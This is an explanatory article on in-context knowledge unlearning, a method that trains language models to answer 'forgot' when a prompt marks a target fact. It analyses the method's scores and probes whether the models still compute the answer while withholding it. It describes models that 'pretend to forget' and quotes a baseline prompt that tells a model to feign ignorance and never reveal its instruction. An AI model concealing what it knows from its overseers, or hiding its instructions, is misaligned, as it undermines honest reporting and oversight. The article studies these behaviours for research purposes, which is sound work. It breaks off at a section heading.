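# In-context knowledge unlearning: training language models to feign forgetting on request

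## What it means to ask a language model to forget

In-context knowledge unlearning is a way of fine-tuning a language model once so that it later withholds whichever fact the prompt names and answers other questions normally. Asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the trained model answers "forgot" if the prompt marks "Paris" as the thing to forget, but answers "Paris" if the prompt marks "Japan". Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo introduced the method in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* and trained three open models to do it. They posted the paper in October 2024 and published it in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025.

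The method is one response to a problem that privacy and copyright law have made urgent. Even after a company deletes a file, it cannot easily delete what a model learned from it, because of how the model stores knowledge.

### How a model holds a fact

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 2 7B, one of the Tokyo group's three models, has about 7 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights until "Paris" is a probable continuation of a question about where the Eiffel Tower is. The same weights also serve many other facts, and no single entry reads "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Researchers have had mixed success finding the weights responsible for a particular fact. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, cites experiments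 in which altering randomly chosen regions of the weights worked as well for unlearning as altering the regions supposedly responsible.

The model turns each token in the prompt into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2 7B). Each layer revises a token's list using the layer's weights and the lists for earlier tokens. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities, and the model uses them to choose the next token, which is the only part of this process the user sees.

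Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, targeted set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes less computation and memory because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction alongside them. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes Wx + BAx, and training changes only the two thin matrices A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at rank 8 hold a total of 65,536. Removing the correction restores the original model.

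### The retrained model as a yardstick

Machine unlearning tries to undo the effect of chosen training data on a finished model. The goal is usually a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, judged against a second model trained from scratch on everything else. Ren and colleagues write the task as minimising the distance D(p, p*), where p* is the retrained model's probability distribution over outputs and p can be any output distribution that a given method can produce.

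Much of the demand for unlearning comes from law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure of their personal data, and copyright holders can demand that a company take down their work. Retraining a model without the data would meet such a request exactly, but it would repeat the most expensive step in building the model. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2024), in *In-Context Unlearning*, call this computationally infeasible for very large models. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that outsiders have no access to a company's training data, so they cannot build the retrained model even to check someone else's work. A developer can prepare for deletions by training on separate slices of data and saving checkpoints, so that a request requires only a partial restart, but this does not help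 with models that already exist.

Most methods therefore settle for an approximation and change the weights of the already trained model. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training adjustment to make the text to be forgotten less probable. It tends to damage unrelated abilities, and the damage accumulates when requests arrive one after another. Ren and colleagues calculate that a model losing 3% of its usefulness per request, a rate they consider optimistic, could lose up to 45% after twenty requests. According to Arguello, Pasquali and Barros (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, weight updates are also hard to audit, and quantization, the routine compression of weights to lower precision, can undo them.

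A more important limit here is that changing the weights affects every user, so it cannot hide a fact from one person and leave it available to another.

### Forgetting by prompt

The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and steer the model when it is used. Arguello and colleagues do this by redirecting hidden states as the model runs. In-Context Unlearning, which Pawelczyk and colleagues posted in 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, uses only the prompt. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt.

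The paper's example is a credit-scoring model whose training data included a record for Alice with the score "positive". To unlearn that record, the prompt begins with Alice's details and a different score, chosen at random, followed by a few other records with their correct scores and then the query. The false score makes the model less confident about Alice. On its own, it leaves the model less confident than one that had never seen her record, so the correct examples are included to reduce the effect. Results were worse when the prompt kept Alice's true score or changed the score of an unrelated record instead.

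Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the method on three classification tasks (the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of Amazon reviews and the topic of news articles) and on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. They used Bloom models of several sizes and Llama 2 7B, with 1 to 20 examples to forget. Unlearning succeeded if a statistical attacker could not tell from the model's confidence on an example whether the model had learned and then unlearned it or had never seen it. With the attacker's false alarm rate fixed at 1%, guessing catches 1% of cases. On SQuAD, with ten examples to forget, the attacker caught 2.47% without unlearning and 1.40% with it. Unlearning also lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 60.3%. Longer prompts slow the model down as well. A single run on Llama 2 7B took 0.42 seconds with one example to forget and 1.64 seconds with twenty.

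Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested how unlearning methods handle larger requests in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* They trained a small Llama model on invented biographies of 200 authors, then applied six unlearning methods to 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. They scored each method by how closely the model's behaviour on the forgotten authors resembled that of a model that had never read about them, which is the standard In-Context Unlearning set out to meet. On ordinary questions, the score for In-Context Unlearning, which changes only the prompt, fell to nearly zero as the number of authors grew. Four methods that change the model itself did substantially better.

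Takashiro and colleagues object that the original tests of In-Context Unlearning mostly concerned classification labels, not knowledge of the world, and, more seriously, that the method works by steering the model into false answers. When they adapted it to factual questions for their own comparison, one of their prompts gave Naguib Mahfouz as the author of *Paradise Lost*. A model that follows such a prompt is liable to name the wrong author instead of withholding the answer.

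Whether a wrong answer is a fault depends on what unlearning is meant to achieve. Pawelczyk and colleagues wanted a model that behaves as if it had never seen the example, and such a model still guesses, often wrongly. A model that had never read about Paris would have no reason to answer "forgot". Ren and colleagues observe that plausible wrong answers imitate ignorance more naturally than an explicit refusal does, and so help to mask the traces of unlearning. But the Tokyo group has in mind somebody using a model at work, for whom a confident falsehood is usually worse than no answer.

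### One model, two audiences

Their setting is an organisation whose model should give confidential information to employees and trusted partners but withhold it from the public. In their example, a company uses a model to help manage projects. The model needs its broad knowledge of the industry for every user, but it should withhold the company's own data from an outside consultant. A Japanese project report on the same work, 髙城 (2025), *深層学習に関する研究* (Takashiro, "Research on Deep Learning"), adds that there is no established mechanism yet for controlling disclosure according to the user, and that retraining the whole model is costly and degrades its performance.

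The proposal is to train the model once to recognise a pair of markers in the prompt. The markers enclose the target, which is the word or phrase the model is to forget. A training run took about ten minutes on eight Nvidia A100 chips or four of the newer H100s. After that, whoever runs the system can name a new target in any prompt without training the model again. The model does not check who is asking, so in the company's case the software around it would presumably insert the target when a consultant logs in and leave it out for an employee.

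Takashiro and colleagues compare their method with four others. Two of the properties they compare follow directly from this motive: whether a method can forget at the time of use, and whether it avoids making up answers.

| Method | How it works | Forgets at time of use | No invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Reverses training on the text to forget | No | No |
| ROME | Edits a single fact in the weights | No | Yes |
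| Knowledge Sanitization | Fine-tunes the model to decline certain questions | No | Yes |
| In-Context Unlearning | Puts wrong labels or answers in the prompt | Yes | No |
| In-context knowledge unlearning | Fine-tunes once, then names the target in the prompt | Yes | Yes |

In-context knowledge unlearning is the only method in the table with a yes in both columns, but this is less impressive than it looks because the authors chose the columns to fit their purpose. The entry for ROME also seems generous. Model editing generally aims to insert a replacement fact chosen in advance, as Qiu and colleagues note, and if the replacement is false, the model will state a falsehood. The table also omits an obvious alternative, which is a plain instruction in the prompt not to reveal the fact. In principle, that would have both properties, but the authors treat it as a baseline in their experiments.

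### Removal and concealment

Unlearning can mean removing a fact from a model so that no one can recover it, or concealing it so that the model retains the fact but does not state it. The usual definition of unlearning does not separate these outcomes, because it only compares the model's outputs with those of a model retrained without the fact. A model could in principle match those outputs while keeping the fact in its weights.

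Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by their intended outcome, which is either removal or suppression, their word for concealment. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the knowledge or the trace that training left. They have to change the weights, since that is where the knowledge is, and most of them are gradient ascent or variants of it. Suppression-intended methods restrict the model's output, though the model may still encode the data. They can act on the prompt, the hidden states, the final scores, or the weights.

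Ren and colleagues class training a model to refuse, with a stock reply such as "I don't know", as suppression, even though it can change every weight in the model. They class prompt-based methods the same way. In-context knowledge unlearning combines the two by training the model to give a refusal that the prompt triggers, and their survey lists it next to In-Context Unlearning among the prompt-based suppression methods. Qiu and colleagues, who sort methods by when they act, place it among those that act at the time of use, despite the initial fine-tuning. The classification as suppression is clearer with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. Ren and colleagues conclude from this that LoRA cannot truly erase what the model has learned, whatever the training objective.

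These labels describe what a method is intended to do, and results can fall short of that. Ren and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees removal by gradient ascent and no direct evidence of it, and they suspect that many removal methods only suppress knowledge. The Tokyo method does not have that problem because it is meant to keep the fact in the model, so that the company's model can withhold it from the consultant and still answer the next employee who asks. That purpose does not determine how the model withholds the fact. The marked fact might drop out of the computation early, or the model might compute the answer and then not give it, which is what the researchers mean when they write that their models "pretend to forget".

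## How the model is trained to say "forgot", and how often it does

In-context knowledge unlearning is trained on questions with short factual answers, each preceded by a target, the information to be forgotten. Takashiro and colleagues call the markers around the target unlearning tokens. A prompt reads: "«UNL»Paris«/UNL» Where would you find the Eiffel Tower?" An ordinary model hasn't been trained to treat the markers as an instruction, so fine-tuning teaches it to do so by pairing many such prompts with the desired output.

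The desired output is "forgot" when the target is the answer to the question (a forget case) and the true answer when it is not (a retain case). In one of the paper's examples, the target is Terry Pratchett and the question is who wrote the Discworld series, so the desired output is "forgot". In another, the target is Robert A. Heinlein and the question is who wrote *Dune*, so the desired output is "Frank Herbert". Both targets are authors' names, so the model cannot tell the cases apart by the kind of word between the markers and has to relate the name to the question.

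### Two losses

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. The paper writes P(r | u, q) for the probability that the model gives response r when the target is u and the question is q. The loss for a forget case is minus the logarithm of the probability of "forgot", and the loss for a retain case is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true answer. Summed over the examples of each kind, with θ standing for the weights, this gives:

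L_forget(θ) = −Σ log P_θ("forgot" | u, q)

L_retain(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(r | u, q)

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ)

Suppose the training data contain the Eiffel Tower question twice, once with "Paris" as the target to forget and once with "Japan". When the target is "Paris", the correct answer is "forgot". A model that gives "forgot" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and one that gives it 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. When the target is "Japan", the correct answer is "Paris", and the same probabilities give the same losses. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in each case has a total loss of 0.21.

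A model that ignores the target cannot get close to that. If it says "forgot" with probability 0.9 in both cases, "Paris" gets at most 0.1, and the total is at least 2.41. It does best by splitting the probability evenly between the two outputs, for a total of 1.39. To get a lower total, the model has to use the word between the markers.

The sum has no weights, so the balance between forgetting and answering depends on how many examples of each kind the training data contain. It also has no term for prompts without markers, the kind an employee would send in the company example.

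Training consists of only one pass through the data, in batches of four, with a learning rate of 0.0002. For the smallest dataset, with about 160 training examples, this is roughly 40 weight updates.

### The experiments

The researchers trained the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B, from Meta, and the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI. They used three datasets:

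- **TOFU** is an unlearning benchmark best known for its invented authors, but the researchers used two of its other parts. They trained on Real Authors, which asks about actual writers, and kept World Facts, which covers general knowledge, for testing.
- **Age** is a database of more than a million famous people who have died. The researchers sampled 180 of them and wrote five questions about each, using 600 questions for training and 300 for testing.
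- **RWKU** is a benchmark for unlearning real-world knowledge. Its 13,131 test items include 2,879 plain questions and 6,984 adversarial attacks. The researchers tested on a fifth of the plain questions and left out the attacks.

In-domain tests use held-out questions from the training dataset, and out-of-domain tests use a different dataset. Takashiro and colleagues excluded the targets marked in training from the test questions, so a model cannot score well by memorising which names go with "forgot". However, all the tests use public facts rather than a company's private data.

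The Forget score is the percentage of forget cases in which the model outputs "forgot". The Retain score is the percentage of retain cases that it answers correctly. Neither score is enough on its own, because a model that always outputs "forgot" gets 100 on Forget and 0 on Retain. A model that ignores the target responds to a question the same way in both cases, so its two scores on a shared set of questions cannot total more than 100. A total well above 100 means the model is using the target.

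The researchers compared their method with four others:

- **Zero-shot prompting** gives the untrained model a written rule about the markers.
- **Few-shot prompting** adds five worked examples to the rule.
- **Gradient ascent** trains the model on marked prompts to make the true answer less likely in forget cases.
- **In-Context Unlearning** puts a false answer in the prompt.

Zero-shot prompting and gradient ascent scored 0 on everything. The table lists the other TOFU results, with the Forget score before the Retain score.

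| Model | Method | Real Authors (in-domain) | World Facts (out-of-domain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Few-shot prompting | 90.0 / 25.0 | 95.7 / 6.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | In-Context Unlearning | 0 / 65.0 | 0 / 43.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | In-context knowledge unlearning | 85.0 / 80.0 | 92.3 / 42.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Few-shot prompting | 100 / 10.0 | 96.6 / 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | In-Context Unlearning | 0 / 90.0 | 0 / 56.4 |
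| Llama 2 13B | In-context knowledge unlearning | 100 / 80.0 | 89.7 / 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Few-shot prompting | 35.0 / 40.0 | 9.4 / 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | In-Context Unlearning | 0 / 5.0 | 0 / 8.5 |
| Mistral 7B | In-context knowledge unlearning | 90.0 / 75.0 | 46.2 / 74.4 |

The trained models clearly use the target. Their totals are 165 to 180 on Real Authors and 121 to 135 on World Facts. With few-shot prompting, the Llama models reach only about 100 on World Facts, because they answer "forgot" to almost every question.

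Outside the training domain, the trained models err in opposite directions. The Llama models withhold the marked fact about nine times in ten but answer fewer than half of the questions they should. Missing knowledge may explain some of those failures but not all, because Llama 2 7B answered 60.7% of the World Facts retain cases correctly when the researchers trained it on Age instead, compared with 42.7% before.

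Mistral answers most of the questions it should, but says "forgot" in fewer than half of the forget cases. For the company with an outside consultant, this is the more serious failure. The Forget score does not show how serious, because Takashiro and colleagues count any output other than "forgot" as a hallucination, whether it is the true answer, a wrong one or a refusal in different words. The company would mainly want to know how often the model reveals the true answer, which the paper does not report. Since Mistral gave the right answer in 74.4% of the retain cases, it probably revealed the true answer in many of the cases where it failed to say "forgot".

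The strict definition can also count a success as a failure. In one example, the researchers ask which three cities are known for the Colosseum, the Eiffel Tower and the Statue of Liberty. When "Paris" is marked for forgetting, the model describes Rome and New York and leaves Paris out, without saying "forgot". This answer would score 0, even though it might suit a company well.

### Why two baselines score zero

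The scores of 0 for zero-shot prompting are weak evidence of whether a plain instruction works. Under the written rule, the model will forget any event described after the marker and be unable to answer questions about it. The rule does not include the word "forgot", so a model that follows it by declining in its own words scores 0 on Forget.

The 0 on Retain is harder to explain. The same untrained Llama 2 13B answered 90% of the Real Authors retain cases with the In-Context Unlearning prompt, so it could produce most of the answers. It may have applied the rule too broadly and refused everything, since the rule is to act normally only if there is no marker, and retain cases have markers too. Or it may have answered in full sentences that the scoring did not accept. Unlike the few-shot prompt, the zero-shot prompt has no instruction to output only the answer.

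The paper does not explain how the researchers matched answers. Takashiro and colleagues do say they avoided TOFU's own metrics because those assume free-form answers, while their model gives only "forgot" or the fact. This suggests that an answer's format affects its score. A fairer test of plain instructions would ask for the word "forgot" and for short answers, without examples.

Gradient ascent also could not score on Forget, because it lowers the probability of the true answer without training the model to say "forgot" instead. Its score of 0 on Retain could reflect real damage to the two 7B models. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama 2 7B fell from 73.9% to 39.6% and Mistral from 81.3% to 35.2%. But Llama 2 13B fell only from 77.5% to 70.4% and still scored 0 on Retain, so either it lost points for format or the damage was limited to marked prompts.

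In-Context Unlearning scores 0 on Forget because it never prompts the model to say "forgot", so few-shot prompting is the only baseline that could do well on both Forget and Retain. The trained method does much better than few-shot prompting. With Llama 2 7B on Real Authors, the two have similar Forget scores, but Retain is 80% for the trained method and 25% for few-shot prompting.

### How precise the scores are

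Every Real Authors score is a multiple of 5, which implies 20 questions per score. The paper says this dataset has 200 entries, but *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), two papers on other unlearning methods, both say it has 100 questions. The figures are consistent if each question appears twice, once as a forget case and once as a retain case. Holding out a fifth of the entries would then give 20 of each.

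With so few questions, the scores are imprecise. The abstract reports up to 95% forgetting with 80% retention. A score of 95% means 19 out of 20, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 99%. For 80%, the interval is about 58% to 92%. The differences between the three trained models on this test could easily be due to chance.

The World Facts numbers are firmer. The paper reports 100 questions, but a score of 92.3% is impossible with 100 questions and matches 108 out of 117, the total that the other two papers also give. The confidence interval for 92.3% is about 86% to 96%.

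These intervals cover only the choice of questions. Training the same model again can also change the result, and the paper appears to contain evidence of this by accident. It reports scores for its method in the main results and again in a comparison of tuning methods, where the method appears as LoRA. The Age scores agree exactly, but the TOFU scores differ:

| Model | Real Authors, main results | Real Authors, tuning comparison | World Facts, main results | World Facts, tuning comparison |
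|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.0 / 80.0 | 95.0 / 85.0 | 92.3 / 42.7 | 85.5 / 44.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 100 / 80.0 | 100 / 95.0 | 89.7 / 44.4 | 94.9 / 31.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 90.0 / 75.0 | 95.0 / 80.0 | 46.2 / 74.4 | 68.4 / 70.1 |

On World Facts, Mistral output "forgot" in 54 of 117 forget cases in one set of results and in 80 in the other. Separate training runs are the most likely explanation, though the paper does not mention the difference or report averages over several runs. The headline figures match Mistral's scores in the tuning comparison, where Llama 2 13B did better, with 100% and 95%.

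### LoRA, full fine-tuning and last-layer tuning

Takashiro and colleagues compare LoRA, full fine-tuning, and tuning only the last layer. They conclude that LoRA gives the best balance and say it adapts the model without overfitting.

The results support this for the two 7B models. With full fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B output "forgot" in only 55% of the forget cases on Real Authors, and Mistral answered only 10% of the retain cases. But for Llama 2 13B, full fine-tuning matched LoRA on Real Authors and did better overall on World Facts, with 90.6% on Forget and 51.3% on Retain. The paper lists only one learning rate, which is common for LoRA but high for full fine-tuning, so the comparison may partly reflect a poor setting.

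Last-layer tuning worked fairly well on Real Authors but transferred badly. On World Facts, Llama 2 7B scored 99.1% on Forget and 5.1% on Retain. A model could reach almost the same total by ignoring the target. Tuning only the last layer seems to teach the model to say "forgot", but it teaches the model much less reliably when to say it.

### Transfer to other datasets

How well the skill transfers to other datasets depends heavily on the training data. The table gives the LoRA models' results on datasets they were not trained on, again with Forget before Retain.

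| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | RWKU | 74.0 / 25.3 | 88.7 / 20.1 | 50.2 / 44.8 |
| RWKU | World Facts | 83.8 / 24.8 | 99.1 / 18.8 | 92.3 / 43.6 |
| Age | World Facts | 32.5 / 60.7 | 23.1 / 47.9 | 14.5 / 65.0 |
| Age | RWKU | 28.4 / 0 | 8.2 / 3.8 | 3.8 / 7.3 |

Models trained on Age did very well on Age itself, with Forget scores of 93% to 100% and Retain scores of 61% to 65%. On World Facts, they mostly answered as if nothing were marked. On RWKU, they rarely gave either "forgot" or the right answer. Mistral's Forget and Retain scores there were 3.8% and 7.3%, while few-shot prompting with examples from Age scored 28.1% and 20.0%. This is an exception to the paper's claim that the method outperforms the baselines both in-domain and out-of-domain.

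The amount of training data cannot explain the failure, since Age supplied more examples than TOFU. Variety may matter more, because the Age questions come from structured records and probably repeat a few forms. A model could learn what the markers mean in those forms only. The paper does not test this. A company adopting the method would need to check it on the kinds of questions its own users ask.

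### General abilities

The training did little harm to the models' general abilities. On seven standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and science, no trained model's score fell by more than 2 points, and some rose slightly. Llama 2 7B went from 79.8% to 77.8% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 73.9% to 75.3% on ARC-Easy.

These tests are the paper's closest measure of how the model responds when a prompt has no target. But they all offer a fixed choice of answers, so they might not show whether the model sometimes says "forgot" in ordinary conversation.

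### Newer models

Llama 2 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, and current models follow instructions far better. No one seems to have replicated the method on newer models. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) compares unlearning methods on the later Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and includes In-Context Unlearning and two kinds of plain prompting, but not this method.

Better models might not need the training if a clear instruction were enough. Researchers now write much more explicit instructions than the zero-shot rule. In *Cortex* (2026), a baseline prompt for Qwen3-4B-Thinking lists ten people, including Stephen King and Confucius, and tells the model to feign complete ignorance of them and never reveal this instruction. It also suggests replies, such as "I'm not familiar with that name."

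Still, selective forgetting without training remains difficult in at least one related setting. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* finds that advanced models struggle to disregard information they should ignore in a test of about 2,000 conversations. That information comes from the conversations, so the result may not carry over to facts stored in the weights.

The closest comparison of training with prompting on a similar problem is in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025), which asked models to write database queries for users with different permissions and to refuse when a user lacked access. It compared prompting, LoRA fine-tuning, and a two-step system in which the model writes a query and then checks it against the access policy. Fine-tuning gave the better balance between refusing and producing queries that work, while the separate check made refusals more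 precise and let through fewer forbidden requests. A company mainly concerned about leaks to an outside consultant may therefore want such a check even if it also trains the model.

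## What the model's layers show

A trained model's output cannot show whether the model computes the true answer before it generates "forgot". Takashiro and colleagues examined their models' layers and concluded that the models "pretend to forget". Their evidence fits that conclusion but does not establish it. Other researchers have since applied stronger tests to models trained with other unlearning methods.

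### The logit lens

A model normally converts only the last layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. For the hidden state h_l after layer l, it computes:

logitlens(h_l) = Softmax(LN(h_l) W_u)

LN is layer normalization, which rescales the hidden state, and W_u is the unembedding matrix. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that GPT-2's predictions move fairly steadily towards the final prediction from layer to layer.

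The lens requires no training, but it can miss facts. The unembedding matrix is fitted to the last layer's hidden states, and a middle layer may hold a fact in a form that later layers can use but the matrix cannot decode. An output of "Paris" shows that the hidden state already points towards that word, but the fact may be present even when the lens gives a different output.

### Where "Paris" and "forgot" appear

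The researchers applied the lens to two prompts that asked where you would find the Eiffel Tower, one with the target "Paris" and the other with the target "Japan". The chat format ends each prompt with a multi-token marker that closes the user's turn. At the second-to-last token of the prompt, the lens gave "Paris" in both cases. "Forgot" appeared at the last token of the prompt whose target was "Paris", and only in the last layer.

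Averages over the World Facts questions showed a similar pattern. In forget cases, the true answer was more probable at the second-to-last token, and "forgot" was more probable at the last. In retain cases, the probability of "forgot" was much lower and the answer appeared at the end of the prompt.

According to the paper's abstract, the models form the correct prediction in the middle layers, keep it up to the final layer, and decide to forget only there. But "Paris" and "forgot" appear at different tokens, so they don't show a single hidden state holding one word for 31 layers and switching to the other in the 32nd. The model generates its reply from the last token of the prompt. It doesn't use its final prediction at the token before, because the prompt already contains what comes next. The last token can draw on the previous token's hidden states, but only those from earlier layers. If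 "Paris" emerges at the second-to-last token only in the final layer, it comes too late to affect the reply. The clearest sign of a switch would be "Paris" as the top prediction at the last token until "forgot" replaces it.

Earlier layers could also prepare the decision to output "forgot" in a form that the lens cannot read, so the word's late appearance does not show that the last layer makes the decision. The comparison of tuning methods provides some evidence for this, since models with only the last layer trained were much worse at distinguishing when to output "forgot" outside the training domain. If the last layer made the whole decision, training it alone should have worked better, although overfitting could also explain the result.

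The paper also describes the method in a way that does not fit well with pretending. It presents the training as a way to suppress the targeted information, and the markers as an instruction to "disregard the enclosed information during processing". If the model computes "Paris" but does not output it, it has not disregarded the fact during processing. The two accounts agree only if "suppress" means making the answer less probable in the output, which is concealment. "Pretend" should also be read only as a mismatch between the middle layers and the output, since the experiments do not test for intention to deceive.

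### The internal answer score

To measure how widely the answer appears, the researchers counted the layers in which the lens ranks it first. The first version of the paper calls this the "unforgotten score", and it is called the internal answer score here:

score = Σ δ(answer token, argmax logitlens(h_l)), summed over layers l = 1 to L

The term argmax picks out the most probable token, and δ is 1 if that token is the answer and 0 if it is not. The paper gives these values for the two 7B models:

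| Training data and test | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full fine-tuning | Llama, last layer only | Mistral, LoRA | Mistral, full fine-tuning | Mistral, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, in-domain | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| TOFU, out-of-domain | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Age, in-domain | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Age, out-of-domain | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

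Both models have 32 layers, so the formula gives a whole number from 0 to 32 for each question. The values in the table must be averages, but the paper does not specify what they are averaged over. If they are averaged only over questions, even the highest value, 0.42, means that for at least 58% of the questions the answer never ranked first in any layer. That would contradict the claim that the models form the answer in the middle layers and keep it. If the values were also divided by the number of layers, 0.42 means about 13 of the 32 layers, which fits the claim much better.

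On the second reading, the LoRA models' out-of-domain scores on TOFU correspond to about four layers for Llama and eight for Mistral. But in-domain, where the method works best, the scores for LoRA and full fine-tuning correspond to at most two layers. On either reading, the in-domain answer is not in the lead all the way from the middle of the model to the end.

Takashiro and colleagues treat the non-zero scores as evidence that the models pretend to forget. Their strongest evidence comes from Mistral after full fine-tuning on TOFU. It output "forgot" in 94.9% of the World Facts forget cases and still scored 0.42. The models trained on Age provide weaker evidence. They scored 0.34 to 0.38 on World Facts but output "forgot" in at most a third of the forget cases there, so the answer may have ranked first because the model was about to output it.

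Last-layer tuning leaves the first 31 layers exactly as they were, so they can still contribute whatever they did to an answer before training. Its near-zero scores therefore cannot show that knowledge was removed, and the researchers are wrong to interpret them as a more aggressive kind of forgetting.

The zeros also suggest that the original models' layers did not rank the answer first on these prompts. A chat model without this fine-tuning would probably start its reply with something like "The Eiffel Tower is located in", so "Paris" would not be its next token. Fine-tuning teaches the model to reply with only the answer, and that alone could make "Paris" show up in earlier layers. A model fine-tuned to give short answers, without any forgetting, would be a useful baseline, but the paper does not include one.

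### Does the lens show recall or copying?

In a forget case, the prompt contains the answer the model is told to forget, such as "Paris". Attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens, can easily copy that word to another position, so the lens might show a copy and not a fact recalled from the weights.

The "Japan" prompt partly answers this objection. It does not contain the word "Paris", so the model must have recalled that answer. The lens also showed "Paris" and not "Japan", so the model does not simply copy whatever word is between the markers. However, this is a retain case, in which the model is supposed to recall the answer. The model could still copy the target when it fits the question and recall the answer only when it does not. A better control would mark the fact without using the answer's words, for example with "the capital of France" as the target.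 If the model output "forgot" and the lens still showed "Paris", copying would be a much less likely explanation.

The answer is also likely to appear inside the model whether or not it is "pretending". The model's task is to say "forgot" if the target is the answer, and the obvious way to do that is to find the answer and compare it with the target. If it works this way, the model has to recall "Paris" before withholding it.

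But the model may not need to find the answer. "Paris" and "Eiffel Tower" occur together so often that a strong association between them could be enough to trigger "forgot". Association would also work for many of the training questions, since Terry Pratchett, for example, is closely linked to Discworld. It would work less well for Robert A. Heinlein and *Dune*, because he is a famous science fiction writer but did not write it. Targets that are closely associated with the question but are not the answer could separate the two explanations. If the target were "Gustave Eiffel" and the model said "forgot" when asked where the tower is, it would probably be relying on association. The paper reports no such test.

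### Moving hidden states between models

The logit lens reads a hidden state without changing it, whereas a causal test changes one and observes the effect on the output. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, ran such a test on two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one fine-tuned on all of TOFU's invented authors (the donor) and one on all but 5% of them (the recipient). They gave both models the same question about an author missing from the recipient's training data, along with any part of the answer that came before the token to be predicted. At one layer, they replaced the recipient's hidden state for the last token with the donor's, then let the recipient finish the computation.

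On its own, the recipient predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, presumably because many of them are common words or follow from the question. With the transplant, it predicted all of them correctly. The recipient had never learned the missing facts, so the transplanted hidden state must have contained the answer. A transplant just before the end of the model is almost certain to work because little computation remains. The earliest layer at which a transplant works is more informative, and it varied widely between inputs.

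Kim and colleagues also tested how accurately the logit lens locates the layer where the transplant starts to work, and it did better than two newer lenses that require training. This supports the Tokyo group's use of the logit lens, at least for models not trained to withhold answers. The donor model in this experiment could still recall the facts and output them normally, so the result shows where an ordinary model forms its answers but not how unlearning affects them.

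The test could be applied here by transplanting a hidden state from a donor, a Tokyo-style model that outputs "forgot" when asked about an invented author, into a recipient that was never trained on that author. If the recipient then output the author's name, the donor's hidden state must have contained the name even though the donor withheld it. The donor might still have copied the name from its prompt, which includes it. Repeating the test with a donor trained to respond to the markers but never trained on the fact would show how much copying contributes.

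Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turn this kind of transplant, known as activation patching, into a score for unlearned models. The recipient is now a model that knows the fact. First, they insert hidden states from a model that never learned it and record how far the log-probability of the answer falls at each layer, a drop written here as D1. Then they insert hidden states from the unlearned model and record the drop D2. If the unlearned model has lost the fact, the two drops should be similar. If it still has the fact, D2 should be close to zero. The score combines the layers where D1 is greater than 0.05:

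depth = Σ D1 × clip(D2/D1, 0, 1) / Σ D1

The clip function keeps each ratio between 0 and 1. A final score of 0 means the fact is intact, and a score of 1 means it is no easier to recover from the unlearned model than from the model that never learned it. In one example, D1 at layer 13 was 1.299 and D2 was 0.299, a ratio of 0.23, so most of the knowledge was still there.

That example also shows how the logit lens can mislead. The model had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, "historical fiction". A score based on the lens was 0.801, which suggests that unlearning had erased most of the fact, but the patching score was only 0.209. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can shift hidden states into a form that the unembedding matrix cannot decode but the recipient's remaining layers can. A low internal answer score in the Tokyo models could have the same cause.

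The closest analogue to the Tokyo method in this study is a model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to the questions it should forget. Its average score was 0.076, so its hidden states still carried nearly all the knowledge. The exception was yes-or-no questions, where it averaged 0.624. Refusal training does not always leave knowledge so intact. The best-ranked model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer scored 0.686, still below 0.77, the value that best separated models that had learned the facts from models that had not.

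These models refuse regardless of the prompt, while the Tokyo models refuse only when the target matches. If the same score were computed for the Tokyo models in forget cases, a value near 0 would mean that the answer is still available when the model outputs "forgot", and a value near 1 would mean that the answer is no longer present in the computation. Even a value near 1 would not show that the knowledge had been removed, because the same model can still answer when the target changes.

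### Decoding and restoring the answer

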